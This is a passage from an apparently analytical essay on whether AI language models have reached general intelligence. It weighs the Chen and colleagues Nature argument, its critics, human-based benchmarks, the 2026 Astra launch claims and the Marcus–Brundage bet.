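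Firestone thought one difference would survive such checks. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Some researchers took this to mean that networks need feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such tasks. A real failure can therefore be limited to the networks tested.

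Tests can also underestimate what language models are able to do. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results because it did not require the extra skill of answering questions about grammar. Similarly, a dyslexic student might fail a written history exam but pass an oral one.

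Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks an ability, but do not treat its success as evidence that it has one. With people, researchers make both inferences. Some caution about a model's success is justified, because it may have memorised the answers. But researchers should be equally careful about failures, which may come from the format of the question or from too little room to reason.

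Any failure can be excused by claiming that a system has the competence but something kept it from showing it. To test that claim, researchers can remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the failure disappears, as it did for GPT-6 Astra when a harness preserved its reasoning. Someone who has to rely on a system tomorrow should still care mostly about performance, because a translator who would do well with a dictionary is not much help without one.

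### Whether the yardstick should be human

Even a fair comparison still uses people as the standard, which some researchers regard as a prejudice. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a machine lacks a real ability if it uses a different method from ours. Block invented his Martians to counter a similar prejudice.

Another complaint is that critics compare machines with an idealised human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this anthropofabulation, the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. For instance, a critic might fault a model for inventing a reason for its answer without checking how often people do the same. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings were inventing reasons too. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes a related habit in judgments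 of animals, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial.

Comparing a machine with humans also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as a kind of perception that some AI systems have and no person does. A profile of ten human faculties can therefore omit a machine's strongest ability, even if it covers everything people do.

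The usual defense of comparing machines with humans is that we have no other standard. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and any test needs at least one case that everyone agrees should pass. Language models also learned from human writing, which makes humans a natural comparison. Millière and Rathkopf accept the comparison as a starting point. They would use human abilities to decide what to look for without requiring a machine to have the same ones, and they expect the list of abilities to change as researchers learn how models work.

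This seems the best answer to the charge, because a single example can't show which of its features are essential. Someone who had seen only pendulum clocks could use one to check that a sundial keeps time, but would be wrong to conclude that every clock needs a pendulum. How much the problem matters depends on the claim. If a company says its machine can replace an office worker, comparing it with office workers is fair. If the claim is only that the machine is intelligent, a failure to resemble people is weak evidence that it isn't.

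### Infants and people with severe memory loss

Several definitions of AGI would exclude some human beings. A six-month-old baby would score zero in reading and mathematics on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. Firestone makes the same point about Brain-Score, which rates machines by how closely they match people's behaviour and brain activity. A small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour despite having a human brain.

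A definition based on learning is more favorable to babies. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. A baby meets this standard if we allow twenty years and a lot of teaching. But we know what a baby can learn only because billions of earlier babies have grown up. A new kind of machine has no such record, so its makers can't claim that it meets the standard before it has learned the tasks.

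Adults with severe memory loss are a harder case for these definitions. In 1985 an infection damaged the brain of the British musician Clive Wearing, who was 46. Afterwards he forgot new experiences within about a minute, yet he could still talk, play the piano and conduct a choir. He would score almost nothing for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so he could not get full marks. Burnell and colleagues say that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, a rule that would also exclude Wearing if it were applied to people.

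Defenders of these definitions can reply that the definitions set a standard for machines and were never meant to judge people. A pilot's licence also excludes many intelligent people without implying that they lack intelligence. But on this reading, a machine that fails the standard has only failed to match a healthy, educated adult, and it might still have a more limited general intelligence, as Wearing did.

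Wearing's case also resembles that of a language model with fixed weights and no saved notes, since both can use what they learned earlier but lose most of what happens next. Anyone who says that such a model can't be generally intelligent because it forgets would have to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to Wearing. A company that wants to use the model for a year-long job has a different concern, which is whether it can do the work. Wearing needed constant care and could not have done such a job.

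## The argument that current systems already qualify

If a definition of general intelligence excludes people like Clive Wearing, one response is to ask no more of a machine than we ask of a person. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, take this approach in a comment for *Nature*. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and they conclude that current language models are already generally intelligent. Their argument goes roughly like this:

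1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person is perfect or can do everything, few make revolutionary discoveries, and a mind could be intelligent without working like ours. So general intelligence requires neither perfection, universality, superintelligence nor similarity to humans.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads.
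4. Current language models say and do things that would lead us to credit a person with general intelligence.
5. Without a good reason to treat models differently, we should draw the same conclusion about them.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It must have breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform strongly within each. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but point out that we can still recognise clear cases. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

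### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty, which Johnson summarises for the University of California.

| Tier | What it asks for | Met by February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
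| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No, but few people meet it either |

The best-known result in the lowest tier comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who reported in March 2025 that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was which. Guessing would give 50%, so the interrogators found the model more convincing than the real people. They were right 27% of the time, below the maximum of 70% that Turing had predicted.

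However, the model had been told to play a shy young person who used internet slang. With only basic instructions, it passed for human 36% of the time. Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program from the 1960s, which had only 200 lines of code, passed 23% of the time. This suggests that five minutes of chat is a weak test of breadth, so the argument depends mostly on the expert tier.

### The objections they answer

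The comment also answers ten objections. The most important is probably that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. If so, they should fail on truly new problems. But models had solved some new problems by February, and the evidence against this objection has become much stronger since.

Another objection is that current systems have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Their reply treats understanding as an ability. Someone who thinks understanding requires an internal structure that matches the world would want to examine the inside of the network, as the Othello researchers did.

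Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of Chen and colleagues' other replies to objections, and philosophers dispute them in the comments. One objection is that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. They regard the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Daniel Story points out that their definition is about the tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body. Hawking is also an imperfect example because he could move normally until he was about 20, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body.

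Chen and colleagues accept that models do not set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when asked. Will Conner objects that general intelligence may include forming new goals in new situations, which the comparison doesn't address. The two sides may be closer than they seem, because a model given the single goal of running a shop for a month would have to set itself hundreds of smaller goals to succeed.

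Chen and colleagues' weakest reply is to the objection that models learn slowly. Models need far more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one. That is true of chess skill, but if intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, as Chollet defines it, the faster learner has shown more of it. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a better answer, because models learned unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people.

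Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models make things up by arguing that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. One commenter replies that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers to distrust. The best models can also do this on short questions, but they have been much worse at judging their own long pieces of work.

The weakness of these replies is that each relies on a different exception. Hawking could barely move, the oracle never started a conversation, and the slow chess master needed ten years. Someone could accept that none of these limitations alone rules out general intelligence and still doubt that a system with all of them is generally intelligent.

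A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* thinks the standard is too lenient in another way. We don't expect one person to master both physics and number theory, because life is short. A model was trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, so its gaps are harder to excuse. This objection is reasonable if we want to know how well a system uses its resources, but it matters less to an employer who wants to know what the system can do.

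### Whether there is one thing to have

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects mainly to the question in the comment's title. He argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a tangle for a single thing. The answer may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another. He also objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence" and that brings to mind science-fiction robots.

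Hendrycks and colleagues measured ten abilities in GPT-5, and its scores ranged from full marks in mathematics to zero for storing new memories, which supports Magnus. But a mixed set of abilities can still have a standard. A decathlon combines ten events that have little in common, and athletes can compete in it because the organisers fixed the events and the points in advance. Chen and colleagues ask for "almost all" human cognitive tasks but don't list the tasks or say how many failures they would allow.

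Edward Feser, a philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition, defines intelligence more strictly, as the ability to grasp abstract concepts, combine them into judgments and reason from one judgment to another. On his view, a machine that produces reasoning-like sentences has only imitated this ability. If grasping a concept means being able to use it in new cases, we can test whether a model can do that. If it means something more, no performance could show that a machine has it, and the disagreement with Chen and colleagues is no longer about what models can do. Searle's Chinese room argument raises the same difficulty.

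Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They replied in *Nature* with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version published online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and not high scores on set tests. They are right that the early definitions emphasised learning and unforeseen problems, but the history is more mixed than they suggest. Gubrud's 1997 definition was partly about replacing human minds in industrial and military work, so economic definitions of AGI are not new.

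### Whether the same inference works for machines

We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do. In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can't judge models the same way, because people and models are not comparable black boxes. We have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of their behaviour. He would accept that a system had AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

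Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but no computer could meet his condition, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The condition also implies that a woman would not be intelligent if neuroscientists could explain everything she says by the activity of her neurons, and nobody would accept that. "Predicting text" describes what a model is trained to do, not how it does it. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained to predict moves, and it did so by keeping track of the board.

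Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous. When we judge other people's intelligence, part of our evidence is that we know they have brains like ours and went to school. He compares this to seeing an apple in a grocery shop. A glance is normally enough to tell you that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Maudlin would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved. He also cites the example of a lookup table that answers every question without any intelligence.

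Maudlin is right that we should use everything we know about where an answer came from, but his example supports testing the apple more carefully, not concluding that it must be fake. If a model appears to have an ability it lacks, the most likely reason is that its training data included the answer or something very like it. Success on well-known riddles is therefore weak evidence of ability, and success on unfamiliar games is much better evidence. The lookup table is not a serious alternative explanation, because no such table could exist.

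Exams also predict less about models than about people. Someone who wins a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad can almost certainly count the chairs in a room. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. That claim is too strong, because models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on most others. But where a model outperforms people is a poor guide to where it falls short of them. The expert tier therefore supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a person with the same medals, unless testers also check the simpler abilities they would take for granted in the person.

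Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that similar behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that had people in them, even ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human raters about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. The models gave confident verdicts when the evidence was mixed, whereas people tended to withhold judgment.

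The pigeons are a poor comparison because they had one skill, while the case for language models rests on how many different things they can do. The news study is more relevant because it shows overconfidence, which matters for breadth, though the difference in method it also shows does not. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a machine could match people's abilities long before companies worked out how to use it.

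### Discoveries since February

In February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still play down the mathematical problems that AI had solved. They wrote that some problems posed by Paul Erdős had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and that the models had mostly recombined existing techniques. Lack of attention has been a less convincing explanation since May, when a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny on 10 September. Many excellent mathematicians had tried to solve the problem, which is one of seven for which the Clay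 Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

OpenAI says that a more capable internal model, not GPT-6 Astra, produced the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Astra had also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, as Axios reported when the model came out.

The problem solved in May is strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. It is harder to say whether any of these results reaches the top tier. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, a model will have done something that almost no mathematician ever has. To be revolutionary, the proof would also have to change how mathematicians think, and it usually takes years to find out whether a proof has done that.

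The discoveries are much weaker evidence of generality. A system could prove great theorems yet be unable to plan a child's birthday party. If one model finds a proof, a second checks it and a third does well at office work, no single model has been shown to do all three. The AGI Society makes the same point about crediting Astra with another model's proof.

A commenter on Leiter Reports asks what "an LLM" refers to, since it could be one conversation, one version of a model, or everything a company runs. The commenter thinks only marketing makes these look like distinct beings with an intelligence of their own. This seems exaggerated, because a set of weights is as definite as any computer file, and anyone with access can test it. But people who claim that AI has reached human level should say which system they mean. If they count all of a company's models together, it is fair to compare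 them with a team of people, not with one person.

### The September claims

Greg Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI was vaguer than the headlines suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model" that would cross most people's threshold. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". Days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

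Jensen Huang has also said that AGI has arrived. He credited Astra's success to training on 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised 400,000 more, Roytburg reports. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In TechSpot's view (2026), he sounded both times as if he was selling chips. His financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

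It wasn't clear that Astra was the best model available. Willison (2026) quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, on whose general index Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra had crossed a threshold that this index measures, so had at least two other models. Astra did much better than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, so whether it looked like a large advance depended on the test.

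The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but such failures would refute Brockman's claim only if AGI has to match people at everything. Chen and colleagues would say that a few odd failures don't matter, just as they don't in a person. Failures would matter if there were a great many of them, or if nobody could predict where they would occur.

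### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

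Other tests on the list require a body. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must go into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. To pass the robot student test, it must enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures how many ordinary human jobs a machine can do.

In the comparison, Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on using a computer's ordinary programs and 41.4% on automating business tasks. These scores show that its abilities are broad and uneven. They don't show how it compares with people, because 41.4% could be far above or far below what an office worker would get in the same time. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

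### Ten tasks and a bet

The AGI Society also includes a list of ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They divide the tasks by the level of human ability required:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
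- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- The most proficient people: write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. A panel of judges will decide who wins. The two sides allow some tailoring to each task, but using ten completely separate systems would not count.

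*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This already looks too pessimistic about some of them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores cover much of the video game task, although "almost any new video game" also includes fast three-dimensional ones. The proposed proof of Navier–Stokes will be a serious candidate for the discovery task if it holds up, and Astra's work in formalising it is some evidence on the last task. The judges may want more, since the bet's test for that task is 20 papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures. People already use models for something close to following a new novel, but the bet requires models to do it reliably, and establishing that takes a proper trial.

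The bet sets a very high bar for human-like generality. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still lose, because it would also need to do two from the last group, which hardly any human could. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. He notes that Marcus also helped write the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Losing the bet would therefore be little evidence against a system's generality, although winning would be strong evidence for it.

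### How much of the dispute is about a word

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that people who argue that AGI has arrived and people who argue that it is decades away often use overlapping evidence. If nobody could use the term, Chen and Marcus would still agree that models win olympiad medals, sometimes make things up and mostly act only when instructed. They differ over whether a system with those traits should be called AGI, and no experiment could decide that.

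They would also still disagree about how well models cope with problems unlike any in their training, which is a question of fact. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models did much better on unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematical problems than Marcus and his co-authors suggested in February. They did less well on open-ended work, and in Epoch AI's November trial no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

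Part of the trouble is that "AGI" is vague. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the number of tasks a system can do and its skill at each vary continuously, so any cut-off is arbitrary. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to approaching a region with no exact border. The Midwest is one such region. Brockman's interviewer begins by asking whether North Dakota, where Brockman grew up, is part of it, and he says it is. Someone could disagree with him while using the same map and agreeing that Iowa is in the Midwest and Oregon isn't.

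The term "AGI" is also ambiguous. One definition requires lasting memory, another the ability to do economically valuable work, and a third quick learning, whereas people who argue about the Midwest have roughly the same region in mind. Toner explains that the differences between definitions might not have mattered if AI had progressed smoothly, as a child does, because a system would then have met them all at about the same time. But AI's abilities are uneven, so a system may meet one definition years before another.

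A contract that refers to AGI needs a precise definition of it, though a vague one does little harm in conversation. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to tie some of the companies' rights to the arrival of AGI, so someone would eventually have had to decide whether it had arrived. Brockman's interviewer said the term finally seems to be out of the agreement.
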